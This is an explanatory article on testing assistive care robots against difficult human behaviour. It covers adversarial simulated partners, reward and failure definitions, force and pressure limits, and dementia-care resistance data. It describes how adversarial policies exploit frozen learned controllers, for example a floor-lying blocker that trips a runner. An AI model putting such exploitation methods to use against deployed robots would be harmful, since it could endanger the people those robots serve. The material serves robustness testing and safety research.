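# Adversarial human behaviour in physical human-robot interaction and how to measure a robot's robustness to it

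## Robots that touch people and the partner who behaves unexpectedly

In physical human-robot interaction, a robot touches a person or works within reach of one. Assistive robots do this to help people dress, bathe, eat or scratch an itch when they cannot easily do so alone. About 55 million people in the United States had a severe disability in 2014, according to *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram et al., 2019). Whether an assistive robot succeeds depends partly on the person, who may move in ways the robot never encountered in training. *Adversarial human behaviour* is behaviour that researchers look for because it makes a particular robot perform badly. The term does not imply that the person means any harm. *Robustness* is the robot's ability to keep working safely when it encounters such behaviour.

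In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), He, Erickson and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm, fixed to a seat, to scratch an itch on the seated person's arm. It succeeded nearly every time with its simulated training partner. One author then took the person's place in virtual reality and tried to make the robot collide with them. Extending an arm, an ordinary response to an offer to scratch it, was enough to set off what the paper calls "unstable rotating behavior" in one of the two robots tested. The other, trained the same way, was harder to disrupt. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from a single expert and no physical robot was involved.

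The explanation lies in how such a robot learns its behaviour. A *policy*, here a neural network, takes in what the robot senses at each moment and outputs the next movement. At every time step, the simulator gives a *reward*, a number that rises when the robot scratches the right spot and falls when it touches the person elsewhere. *Reinforcement learning* repeats the task many times and adjusts the network so that movements followed by a high total reward become more likely. Erickson and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated attempts of 20 seconds for each policy, which would take more than eleven days without a break with a human volunteer. Simulation makes this much practice possible, but while the robot becomes good at the situations that came up in those attempts, its behaviour in other situations is unknown.

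### The task as a problem for two agents

The person in the chair is also an agent with their own policy. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes an assistive task as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent chooses its own actions (decentralised), neither sees everything (partially observable), and what happens next depends only on the present state and the two actions (Markov). For itch scratching, the elements are as follows.

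| Element | Meaning | In itch scratching |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States | The positions and motion of both bodies, the contacts between them, and the place of the itch |
| $A_R, A_H$ | Actions of robot and human | Movements of the robot's seven joints; movements of ten joints in the person's right arm and upper chest |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The physics of the simulator |
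| $\Omega_R, \Omega_H$ | What each agent can observe | Robot: its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints, contact forces. Person: their own joint angles and the position of the robot's tip |
| $O$ | Probability of each observation | The link from the state to what each agent senses |
| $R$ | Reward, the same for both | A gain for scratching the itch, a loss for contact elsewhere |

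A pair of policies, $\pi_R$ for the robot and $\pi_H$ for the human, then has an expected total reward over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R\big(s_t,\ \pi_R(\mathbf{o}^R_t),\ \pi_H(\mathbf{o}^H_t)\big)\right]$$

The bold $\mathbf{o}$ stands for everything an agent has observed so far. The robot needs this history because the location of the itch is in the hidden part of the state. During training, the reward gives the robot some help because it depends on that location. With a real user there is no reward signal, so the robot has to infer what the person needs from their movements and the contact forces. The person's movement is therefore the robot's main evidence, and the robot learned to interpret it from whichever partner it trained with. The score $J$ depends on both the robot and the human, so a robot's score is undefined until the human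 is specified.

### Training the robot and the person together

That partner has to come from somewhere. Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, trained both sides at once, a method they call *co-optimisation*. Their robot pulls a hospital gown or a T-shirt onto a simulated person, and the training adjusts two sets of network weights, $\theta_H$ for the human and $\theta_R$ for the robot, to raise one shared reward:

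$$\max_{\theta_H,\,\theta_R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)\right]$$

The two networks share no connections. The human network also receives a description of the person's physical capability, such as muscle strength or the limits of the elbow, while the robot must infer this from its sensors. When Clegg and colleagues used a reward designed for people dressing themselves, the robot stretched the garment against the person's neck or pushed the person hard. When they added a strong penalty on force from the start of training, the robot held the gown just out of reach and never dressed anyone. They got usable behaviour by training with a weak penalty first and then strengthening it.

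Assistive Gym, an open-source simulator, extends the method to itch scratching, bed bathing, feeding, drinking, dressing and lifting an arm back onto a bed. It models four commercial robots (the PR2, Jaco, Baxter and Sawyer). Its simulated people have male or female bodies of median size with 40 movable joints, and each is randomly given one of three impairments. Tremor adds an offset of up to 20 degrees that reverses direction at every time step. Weakness reduces joint strength to as little as a quarter, and limited range of motion reduces the joint limits to as little as half. Erickson and colleagues compared robots trained with a person who held still to robots trained with a co-optimised person. The figures are successes in 100 trials for whichever robot earned the highest reward.

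| Task | Person holds still | Person trained with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

The average gain is 30.4 percentage points. This excludes arm lifting, at 8% with a still person, because an active person can often lift the arm unaided. Some of the gain comes from the person's own movements. In the scratching task, the simulated person learns to rotate the arm so that the robot can reach its underside. Real people do this too, so a good model should include it. But a robot whose partner always turns the arm has little need to learn how to reach around it.

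Pairs optimised together develop habits of this kind, some of which don't resemble care. In the 2022 experiments by He and colleagues, simulated people swung their arms about and were more likely to scratch the itch themselves when the penalty for effort was low, but held the arm steady and exposed the itchy spot when movement was penalised more heavily.

These habits can cause failures when the partner changes. Clegg and colleagues took policies trained with a fully capable simulated person and tested them on one-armed dressing of a person with impairments. Success stayed at 100% when the arm moved involuntarily, but fell to 57% with limited elbow movement and 53% with muscle weakness. Training specifically for weakness raised the 53% to 99%. The comparison probably overstates how much the robot contributed to the failures, because the simulated person had also trained with a strong arm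 and had never learned to manage a weak one.

A robot trained to scratch people's itches can do much worse when the itch is in a new place. He et al. divided the area of the arms into four portions, trained robots with people whose itch lay in three of them, and tested with people whose itch lay in the fourth. In the simplest version, a network with a short memory had a normalised reward of 0.79 with familiar people and 0.25 with unfamiliar ones. Their own method, which learns to tell people apart by predicting their next movement, fell only from 0.75 to 0.48. They still expect it to fail with an adversarial human because it has no safe fallback behaviour.

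Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, ran this kind of test on a larger scale, in a much faster simulator inspired by Assistive Gym. For each task they trained 630 simulated people with differing disabilities and differing preferences about force, speed and repeated contact. They discarded the robots from that stage, trained new ones with part of the population and tested them on the rest. The robots earned less reward with partners who had new combinations of preferences, a shortfall they call a coordination gap. The gap shrank significantly when the training and test partners were alike. More variety in training evidently helps, but only with the kinds of behaviour it includes, and nobody has a complete list of how people behave while being bathed.

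### Hostility, error and involuntary movement

Difficult behaviour has at least three sources. Some is deliberately hostile, as when a person strikes the robot arm or provokes it to see what will happen. More of it, presumably, comes from ordinary error or a change of mind. Someone thinks the robot has finished and lowers their arm, turns to answer a visitor, or decides halfway through a sleeve that they would rather not wear the gown. Some movement is involuntary, as in tremor or dyskinesia, a class of disorders in which muscles move without the person's intention.

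Deliberate and involuntary movements are very different matters for a care provider, because a care home can ask a resident to stop hitting the robot but not to stop having a tremor. The robot's sensors may not distinguish the two. They register joint positions and contact forces, and an arm that shoots out in anger can follow the same path as one in a spasm.

An adversarial search trains or selects a simulated person's policy by one criterion, a low reward for the robot. It produces a pattern of movement without specifying a motive, so the result could be a blow, a blunder or a spasm. Somebody must then judge whether a real person could move that way, for whatever reason.

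Random variation is a weaker test of robustness. The involuntary movement in the dressing experiments was random noise of up to 15% of each joint's range, and the robot coped with all of it. That result does not show whether the robot would cope if movements of the same size were concentrated in the few motions it handles worst.

### Opponents that win from the floor

Experiments in simulated sport show clearly how much direction matters. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used humanoid figures that had learned two-player games by self-play, competing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner must cross a finish line and a blocker must stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. Because the runner's policy no longer changes, the runner can be treated as part of the environment, which reduces the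 two-player game to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for one agent. The attacker only has to play against the runner and needs no access to the inside of its network.

The new blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner. It never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its footing without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

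To find out how this worked, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The mask raised a normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker the masked runner won 99% of the games. The adversarial blocker had been winning by holding its body in positions that, when seen, made the runner's network produce bad movements. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time. Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's wins to around 10%, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that tripped the runner.

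Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the result to rock-paper-scissors because the normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the ordinary runner. His most important point for assistive robots is that the runner performed well on average but extremely poorly in the worst case. Hardly anyone would have found that case by hand, because a figure flailing on the floor does not look like a challenging opponent.

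### From opponents to partners

The method of freezing a policy and training an adversary to minimise its reward can't be carried straight over to a robot and a simulated patient. Gleave and colleagues deliberately kept to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because in a collaborative game "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". An adversary in a zero-sum game cannot exploit a policy that plays a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), so a heavy loss to a contorted blocker reveals a fault in the runner. Itch scratching offers no such standard, because a person who keeps the arm behind their back deprives even the best possible robot of its reward, and the low score then reflects the person's conduct.

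A robot that prepares for a perfect partner is making an optimistic assumption, and He and colleagues warn that its performance can be dramatically poor when the real partner falls short. In a competitive game, preparing for a perfect opponent is pessimistic but safe, since a weaker opponent only makes the game easier.

So the obvious measure of robustness, the lowest value of $J(\pi_R, \pi_H)$ over every possible human policy, is nearly useless, because almost any robot fails if the simulated person may do anything. Two robots of very different quality would both score at the bottom, and the motion that defeats them might be one that no patient has ever made. In their 2023 paper, He and colleagues add that the size of the disturbance is no guide either, because a robot may fail under a small adversarial change to the person's motion yet cope with a large natural one. Restricting the simulated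 person too tightly makes the search uninformative, because it then returns behaviour close to the training partner's. A useful search needs some limit on the person's behaviour, which can be a formal constraint that rules out self-sabotage or the graded trade-off between natural and damaging behaviour that He and colleagues call the natural-adversarial frontier.

Systematic testing of this kind is still rare. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers on AI systems that act in the physical world, and they describe safety work there as being at a "formative stage". They list dozens of attacks on robot control policies, including altered camera images, planted triggers and adversarial opponents. Their shorter section on interaction with humans sorts recent work into two categories, the safe handover of objects and the manipulation of trust. Neither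 covers robots that wash or dress people. They judge that the field has no systematic tools for finding safety weaknesses in human-robot interaction. One reason is that it is neither ethical nor legal to run trials in which a robot may injure the participant. Li and colleagues call for simulated or mixed-reality humans to stand in for real ones, but they also say that existing simulators represent human behaviour poorly.

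## Defining what counts as failure and harm

Before training an adversarial human, a tester has to decide which outcomes the simulated person is rewarded for causing. The simplest choice is to reward it for lowering the robot's own reward, but the search then targets only what that reward penalises. If the robot's reward has no penalty for hitting a patient in the face, the simulated person has no incentive to provoke such a blow, and a robot that would deliver one can still score well on the test.

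There are at least six things a tester could ask the simulated person to cause, and each has a blind spot.

| Target of the search | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low total reward | Anything the reward penalises | The difference between an idle robot and a violent one |
| Task failure | A robot that never finishes | A robot that hurts the person and then finishes |
| Contact with the wrong body part | Blows to the face or chest | A hard blow to the right part |
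| Excessive force or pressure | Contact likely to hurt | Near misses |
| High speed near the body | Blows that would be severe if they landed | Slow crushing |
| Too little separation | Near misses | Anything on a body part the robot has to touch |

Defining failure as low total reward has the practical advantage that the total changes at every time step, which gives the simulated person something to learn from. He and colleagues warn that their search does not work where rewards are sparse. A target such as "more than 65 newtons on the face" is sparse because it gives no reward until the first bad collision. A tester could also reward intermediate steps, such as fast robot movement close to the face. Even then, a simulated person rewarded for any contact may learn to headbutt a stationary robot, so it helps to record which of the two was moving.

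### What the Assistive Gym reward counts

Erickson and colleagues built the reward in Assistive Gym from two parts, one of which is for progress on the task. In itch scratching, the robot earns reward by bringing its tool close to the itch, pressing there with less than 10 newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water) and making small scratching motions. In bed bathing, it earns reward by wiping away markers spaced 3 cm apart on the arm; in feeding and drinking, by getting food or water into the mouth; in dressing, by pulling the sleeve towards the shoulder; and in the sixth task, by lifting the arm towards the torso.

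The other part, which they call human preference, can only subtract:

$$r_H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

Here $C_i(s)$ is the size of one kind of discomfort in the current state $s$, and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The switch $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the term applies to the task and 0 otherwise.

| Discomfort | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force applied away from the target | 0.01 |
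| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth too fast | 1.0 |
| Force from a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

These terms are a sensible list of what people dislike, but they measure injury poorly. If the units are newtons and metres per second, a 25-newton push in the wrong place is penalised no more per time step than moving the hand at one metre per second. The penalty for misplaced force depends on where the target is, and it is no larger for force on the head. Because the total reward is a sum over time, a blow that lasts one step can reduce it less than a long stretch of mild clumsiness.

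When He and colleagues prepared the itch-scratching task for their adversarial search, they found that the original reward did not fully capture the robot's unwanted behaviour, such as swinging its arm about and hitting the person in places it should not touch. They increased the penalty for keeping the tool far from the person and added a penalty for contact anywhere other than the arms. Without those changes, little would have steered a search for low reward towards the swings and collisions that worried them.

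Increasing the distance penalty discourages wild swings, but it also penalizes a robot for backing away when the person starts to flail, which may be the best thing it could do. The new contact penalty doesn't cover a hard blow to the arm itself.

### When waiting and striking earn the same score

A single score can leave out much of what happened during an attempt. In an invented example, an attempt lasts 100 steps. The robot gains 3 points for each step of scratching, loses 1 point for each step spent far from the arm, and loses 1 point per newton of force for each step of contact with the head.

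| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps far from the arm | 100 (−100 points) | 40 (−40 points) |
| Steps scratching the itch | 0 | 30 (+90 points) |
| Contact with the head | None | 150 newtons for one step (−150 points) |
| Total | −100 | −100 |

Robot A stayed back and did nothing. Robot B scratched the itch and hit the person hard in the head. It spent its other 29 steps near the arm and earned no reward for them. An adversarial search that minimises reward would rank the two outcomes equally. It would probably find many more cases like Robot A's, because keeping an arm out of reach is easier than getting the robot to hit someone.

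Using the success rate instead makes the problem worse. He et al. count an attempt as a success once the robot has made meaningful contact for 25 time steps, so Robot B succeeded and Robot A failed.

A tester should record task failure and harm separately, and decide afterwards whether to combine them. He et al. asked five people to watch recorded attempts and rate separately, from 0 to 7, how well the robot achieved the scratching goal and how much danger it caused. They then subtracted the goal rating from the danger rating to get a single danger score. Under that formula, a robot that does nothing (0 for both) gets the same score as one that scratches perfectly while being as dangerous as possible (7 for both), although the separate ratings distinguish them.

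### Success and safety in HARP-Bench

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far task success and safety diverge for robots that handle objects near people. A simulated robot works at a table on 37 tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting food in a skillet, alongside an animated person who may signal what the robot should do, complete some of the job, get in the way, or do unrelated work nearby. Any collision with the person makes the attempt a failure. The researchers also recorded how often collisions happened, how close the robot came to the person, and what share of the time it spent within 10 cm of them.

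They tested four learned policies, with 100 attempts per task. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn to imitate demonstrations, while π0 and SmolVLA are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two hand-programmed experts served as references, one with full information about the person's pose and activity and one with none.

| Policy | Success | Attempts with a collision | Time within 10 cm | Average closest distance |
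|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with information about the person | 99% | 0% | 5.7% | 15.8 cm |
| Expert without it | 48% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 12.6 cm |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 9.5% | 12.0 cm |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 9.5 cm |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 10.4 cm |

Of the learned policies, π0 succeeded most often, but it collided with the person about twice as often as ACT, which did best on all three safety measures. The expert without information about the person succeeded far more often than any learned policy, but it also hit people the most. A simple trade-off in which robots that do more also hit more doesn't explain all of these results, because SmolVLA did badly on both success and collisions.

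The safety measures rank the policies differently. Diffusion Policy spent more time close to the person than π0 did but had fewer collisions. Closeness is also not harmful in itself, since the best expert spent 5.7% of its time within 10 cm without touching anyone.

The trials do not show how much the ranking would change if the researchers retrained each policy from scratch. The person's movements follow a script, so the trials do not search for the worst case. The collision check is geometric, so a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a punch. Zhou and colleagues chose the 10 cm threshold themselves, and it does not account for speed.

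These measures need adapting for a robot that bathes or dresses someone. When a robot successfully washes a person's arm, its distance from the arm is zero most of the time, so the tester also needs to know how hard it pressed. Distance is still useful for the parts of the body that the robot has no reason to touch, above all the face and neck.

### Limits on force and pressure

The best-known numerical limits for contact come from ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people (ISO, 2016). It sets limits for 29 places on the body. As the consultancy IBF Solutions explains, it distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps a body part so that it cannot get away, from *transient* contact, in which the robot only pushes the body part aside. Pressure limits matter most for edges and tools,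 and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives limits of 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimetre for the face, the most sensitive area, and uses them to check the study's own robot arm. The arm's torque was capped at 25 newton-metres, which at a reach of 0.8 m gives a force of 25 ÷ 0.8 = 31.25 newtons. Spread over an assumed contact area of 4 cm², that is 7.8 newtons per square centimetre, so both values are well within the limits. However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions, since at half the reach the same torque produces 62.5 newtons, just under the force limit. The calculation also assumes a steady push and ignores the momentum of a moving arm.

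The limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain, but the evidence for them is weaker than their precision implies. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that the pressure limits came from a study in which 100 volunteers had a small block pressed into their skin. The force limits for blunt contact came from a literature survey, and Behrens and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

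They therefore ran their own study with 112 volunteers. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block or a foam pad into the body at 1 mm per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and pressed a switch. In the impact tests, a pendulum hit the same spot at gradually increasing speeds until the volunteer said stop. Some of their proposed limits follow, with pressure in newtons per square centimetre and force in newtons.

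| Place | Clamping: pressure | Clamping: force | Impact: pressure | Impact: force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Jaw muscle | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Neck muscle (estimate) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 50 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Forearm muscle | 50 | 100 | 140 | 170 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 370 | 260 |

Like the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, these values are 75th percentiles of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the group had already begun to feel pain by that point. Behrens and colleagues estimated the neck values by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2, because doctors ruled out testing so close to vital nerves.

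They also suspect that the older pressure data are flawed. When they repeated that study's method on a control group of 11 people, the older values were almost three times as high as the new ones on average. The gap was widest at the abdomen, where the 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre in the older study and 49 in the new one. The control group was small, but the results of *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* support their suspicion. In that study, pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but the maximum that volunteers could bear was above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruising.

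Behrens and colleagues cite initial findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. Pain is therefore an early warning of injury, at least in healthy people. They worry that limits based on pain will make factory robots needlessly slow.

Comparing a simulated blow with any of these limits takes care because the simulation may understate the force. In the scratching experiments of He and colleagues, 100 time steps cover 15 seconds, so each step lasts 0.15 seconds. Behrens and colleagues sampled impact forces 10,000 times a second because the force rises and falls so quickly. A tester who logs force only once per step can miss the peak. Assistive Gym also limits the strength of the robot's motors to discourage forceful behaviour, so its simulated forces may be lower than those a real robot could produce.

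### Whether the limits suit a frail or older person

Formally, factory limits do not apply to care. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published but due for revision, and most of its requirements have moved into ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot installations. The contact limits are in an annex that is guidance, while the annex on safe separation distances is mandatory (ISO, 2025). The standard is meant to cover "working adults" and expressly excludes the healthcare of a person, aids for the physically impaired and service robots open to the public (ISO, 2025).

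ISO 13482 is a closer match. ISO (2014) wrote it for personal care robots, including those that touch people. It covers users "irrespective of age or capability" but excludes robots that count as medical devices. It is much less helpful on numerical limits; ISO noted at the time that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts. According to ISO, a second edition, widened to service robots in general, was still a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026.

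A tester who needs a numerical limit for an assistive robot is therefore likely to use one set for factory robots, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will be suitable. Behrens and colleagues tested working-age volunteers, who were 16 to 67 years old and averaged about 40. Doctors had screened out anyone whose health problems might cause complications or bias the results, which would presumably exclude many of the people an assistive robot is for.

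Behrens and colleagues cite earlier research in which age had little or no effect on pain thresholds. But if an older person's frail skin bruises or tears at a lower load while pain begins at the same load, the safety margin of roughly three between pain and injury shrinks and could disappear. Pain may not work as a warning at all for someone who has reduced sensation or cannot easily say that they are in pain.

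Factory limits are also meant for a different kind of contact, usually a single accidental bump or squeeze. A robot that washes or dresses someone touches them on purpose, for minutes at a time, and drags cloth across the skin. Behrens and colleagues could not test whether such sideways forces cause pain, because their clamping device measured force in only one direction. They think direct pressure is the main cause of pain, which may well be right, but fragile skin can tear when pulled sideways.

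The limits are still useful. A simulated blow that exceeds the factory limit for the face is alarming for any patient, though a result below the limit proves little about a frail patient's safety. The safest practice is to record the peak force, pressure and speed for each body part, so that a clinician can later apply a stricter limit without anyone rerunning the search.

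## Finding out how people really move, err and resist

After deciding which harms to look for, a tester has to know which human movements could lead to them. Before calling a movement plausible, the tester needs evidence that people receiving this kind of care make it, and needs to know who makes it, how often, what triggers it and what path the limb takes. Nurses and dementia researchers have published a good deal about who resists care and why, but they mostly record counts and categories rather than the joint angles needed for a simulator.

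### Resistance during washing and dressing

People with dementia often resist help with personal care, and bathing provokes more resistance than any other task. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) studied 240 residents with dementia in six nursing homes in New York state. An observer at each bath recorded, for every 30 seconds, whether the resident showed behaviours such as grabbing, hitting, kicking, protesting or yelling. The figures are the average share of bath time with each behaviour before the staff had any special training. Those for hitting, kicking and biting include attempts.

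| Behaviour | Homes trained first (263 baths) | Homes trained later (403 baths) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for help or protesting | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| Yelling | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Grabbing the carer | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Hitting | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Kicking | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Biting | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Any physical aggression | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Any physical or verbal behaviour | 22.6% | 25.4% |

Protests were far more common than blows, and the most common physical act was grabbing. Baths lasted 9.4 minutes on average at the start of the study, or about 19 intervals, so 5% of bath time is roughly one interval per bath. The 5% figure probably overstates how long the behaviour lasted, because a one-second slap counts as a whole interval. For physical aggression, the standard deviation was about three times the mean, which implies that most baths had little or none and a few had a great deal. A simulated patient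 who grabs the robot 4% of the time would therefore resemble hardly any of these residents.

Observers agreed least about the rare acts. They scored 0.85 for grabbing but only 0.38 for biting and 0.32 for kicking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A tester can safely assume that some residents kick, but can't rely on the exact rate.

Video gives more detail. In *Nurturing Attentiveness*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 people with advanced dementia as relatives or care-home staff cleaned their teeth, shaved them or helped them with outer clothing. They coded 13 kinds of refusal, including turning away, pushing the carer, gripping an object, clenching the mouth and pressing the limbs against the body. The last of these keeps a carer from washing the armpits or groin, as *Description of Process and Content of Online Dementia Coaching for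 Family Caregivers* explains. Refusals occurred in 32% of the five-minute sections of video, and in 66% of the sections the person mostly took an active part in the care, so a test population made up only of people who resist would also be unrealistic.

In *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022) asked carers of people with advanced dementia about the previous month, and 88 of 129 reported at least one kind of refusal. People who were more agitated, or who depended more on others for daily activities, refused in more ways. These reports, which rely on carers' memories, suggest that the patients who most need physical help are also the most likely to resist it.

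Published rates of aggression vary widely. *Prevalence of physical and verbal aggressive behaviours and associated factors* reports aggression in 21% of older residents in long-term care around Quebec City, and cites earlier work that put the rate in institutions between 8% and 91%. Differences in measurement explain part of the spread. Regier, Choi and Gitlin (2019), in *REJECTION OF CARE IN PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA*, point out that a leading clinical scale counts refusal of care as agitation, although their analysis of 250 people with dementia separated it from restlessness and from attempts to leave. Any single rate for "aggression" that a tester quotes therefore depends largely on how the term was defined.

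Studies of dementia also miss many aggressive people. In *Experience of aggressive behaviour of health professionals in home care services*, home-care workers described 94 aggressive incidents from the previous week, and the aggressor had dementia in 51 of them. Some of the other 43 involved clients with depression or addiction, and in a few the aggressor was a relative.

### What the carer did just before

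Much of this behaviour is a response to something the carer has just done. *Assaultive behavior in Alzheimer's disease* (Somboontanont, Sloane and colleagues, 2004) looked at what immediately preceded assaults during bathing. Assaults were significantly more likely when carers sprayed water without telling the resident first or touched the feet, armpits or perineum, when the resident seemed too hot or too cold, and when several carers were present. *Bathing without a battle* (Sloane, Hoeffer and Somboontanont, 2006) adds washing the hair and arguing with the resident.

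Patients' pain and the way caregivers speak to them are also associated with resistance to care. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) observed 88 care encounters with 16 hospital patients, who rejected care in 48.9% of them. Each one-unit drop in pain was associated with 63% lower odds of rejection. Rejection was also less likely when nurses used less elderspeak, a kind of baby talk used with old people. In *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care*, a randomised trial by Williams, Perkhounkova and Herman, larger reductions in elderspeak predicted larger reductions in resistance.

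If carers provoke some of the resistance, gentler care should reduce it, and trials mostly support this. Sloane and colleagues compared two gentler ways of bathing with the usual one among 69 residents of 15 nursing homes, and both reduced the behaviour. When Gozalo and colleagues had staff trained in such methods, the combined physical and verbal behaviours fell by 18.6%, though the drop in physical aggression alone was not statistically significant. The 2022 survey by Backhouse and colleagues found no effect of dementia training, but it asked about training of any kind. Carers who reported refusals were also more likely to have had some training (48% against 22%), perhaps because they sought it after having a difficult patient.

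This dependence on the carer limits how useful any recording can be for testing a robot. A robot that starts washing an armpit without warning combines two known triggers, and footage of a patient with a gentle nurse won't show how the patient would react to that. Rates measured with human carers also don't carry over to robots, because a machine might frighten people more than a nurse does, or embarrass them less.

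Researchers also disagree about what to call the behaviour. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* describes a line of research that treats refusals as meaningful communication about the care, and Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026), in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, criticise the assumptions about refusal in a widely used training video on bathing. This matters for robot testing because somebody who pulls an arm away may be withdrawing consent, in which case the robot ought to stop. A score based only on how much skin was washed would count that correct response as a failure.

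### Spasm, tremor, weakness and stiffness

Studies of resistance are a poor source of evidence about involuntary movement. Gozalo and colleagues, for example, excluded people with Huntington's disease, which causes uncontrolled movements. Observers can also confuse involuntary movement with resistance. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* lists stiffening the body as a form of refusal, but an arm also stiffens when somebody moves it quickly if it has *spasticity*, an abnormal muscle response to stretching that often follows a stroke or spinal injury.

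Clinicians have standard measures for these conditions, but most yield grades that do not translate directly into motion. On the Modified Ashworth Scale, an examiner bends a relaxed limb and rates the resistance from 0 to 4 by feel. On the Penn Spasm Frequency Scale, patients report how often they have spasms, from 0 for none to 4 for more than ten an hour. Neither scale measures the speed or path of an arm during a spasm, so a tester simulating one also needs recordings from motion sensors.

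Tremor is easier to specify because it repeats, but a simulated tremor can still be unrealistic. Textbooks usually give the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease as four to six cycles a second. The tremor in Assistive Gym reverses at every time step, so with the 0.15-second steps of the scratching experiments, a full cycle would take 0.3 seconds, or about 3.3 cycles a second. This is slower than the usual range, so a robot that copes with the simulated tremor may not cope with a Parkinson's tremor.

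Weakness usually varies between muscles. After a spinal cord injury in the middle of the neck, a person may be able to bend the elbow but not straighten it, because the nerves to the triceps leave the spine lower down than those to the biceps. This strongly affects how the person can help with a sleeve, but a simulator that multiplies the strength of every joint by the same factor cannot reproduce it. Limited range of motion is also hard to describe with one number per joint. A clinician can measure the angle at which a shoulder stops, but that angle may depend on the position of the elbow, and pain may stop the movement well before the joint does.

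These limits also change how people resist. Someone too weak to push a robot away can still clamp an arm to their side, and someone whose elbow will not straighten cannot make the long reaching movement that a search might otherwise find. A model that combines a healthy person's resistance with an impaired body, or the reverse, does not represent a real patient.

### Where a reference set can come from

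Testers judge whether a simulated movement is natural by comparing it with a *reference set*, a collection of human trajectories that represent ordinary behaviour. They can get such a set in four main ways.

| Source | Cost | What it covers | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in simulation with a robot | Computing time, and little else once the simulator exists | As many variations as the designer can describe | People who don't want the task done, and anyone whose impairment the designer omitted |
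| Recordings of patients and carers | Consent, equipment, and months of fieldwork | Real bodies and real reactions, but to a human carer | People who refuse filming or are too ill for it; the most private tasks |
| People in virtual reality | Volunteers' time and a working simulator | Live reactions to a robot, without its touch | People who cannot tolerate a headset or follow the instructions |
| Motion from generative models | Computing time and checking | Anything a written prompt can describe | People who are rare in the model's training data |

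Recordings are slow to collect and selective. Only 81 of the 260 patients and carers in the survey by Backhouse and colleagues opted into filming. The carers then chose activities that they thought neither side would mind having on camera, and the researchers filmed no bathing or toileting. This was ethically right, but it excluded the situations in which resistance is most likely. Gozalo and colleagues chose live observation over video because it was cheaper and less intrusive, so their data contain no trajectories. Their sample also shrank from 240 residents in the first round to 123 in the third, and at least 53 residents died during the study.

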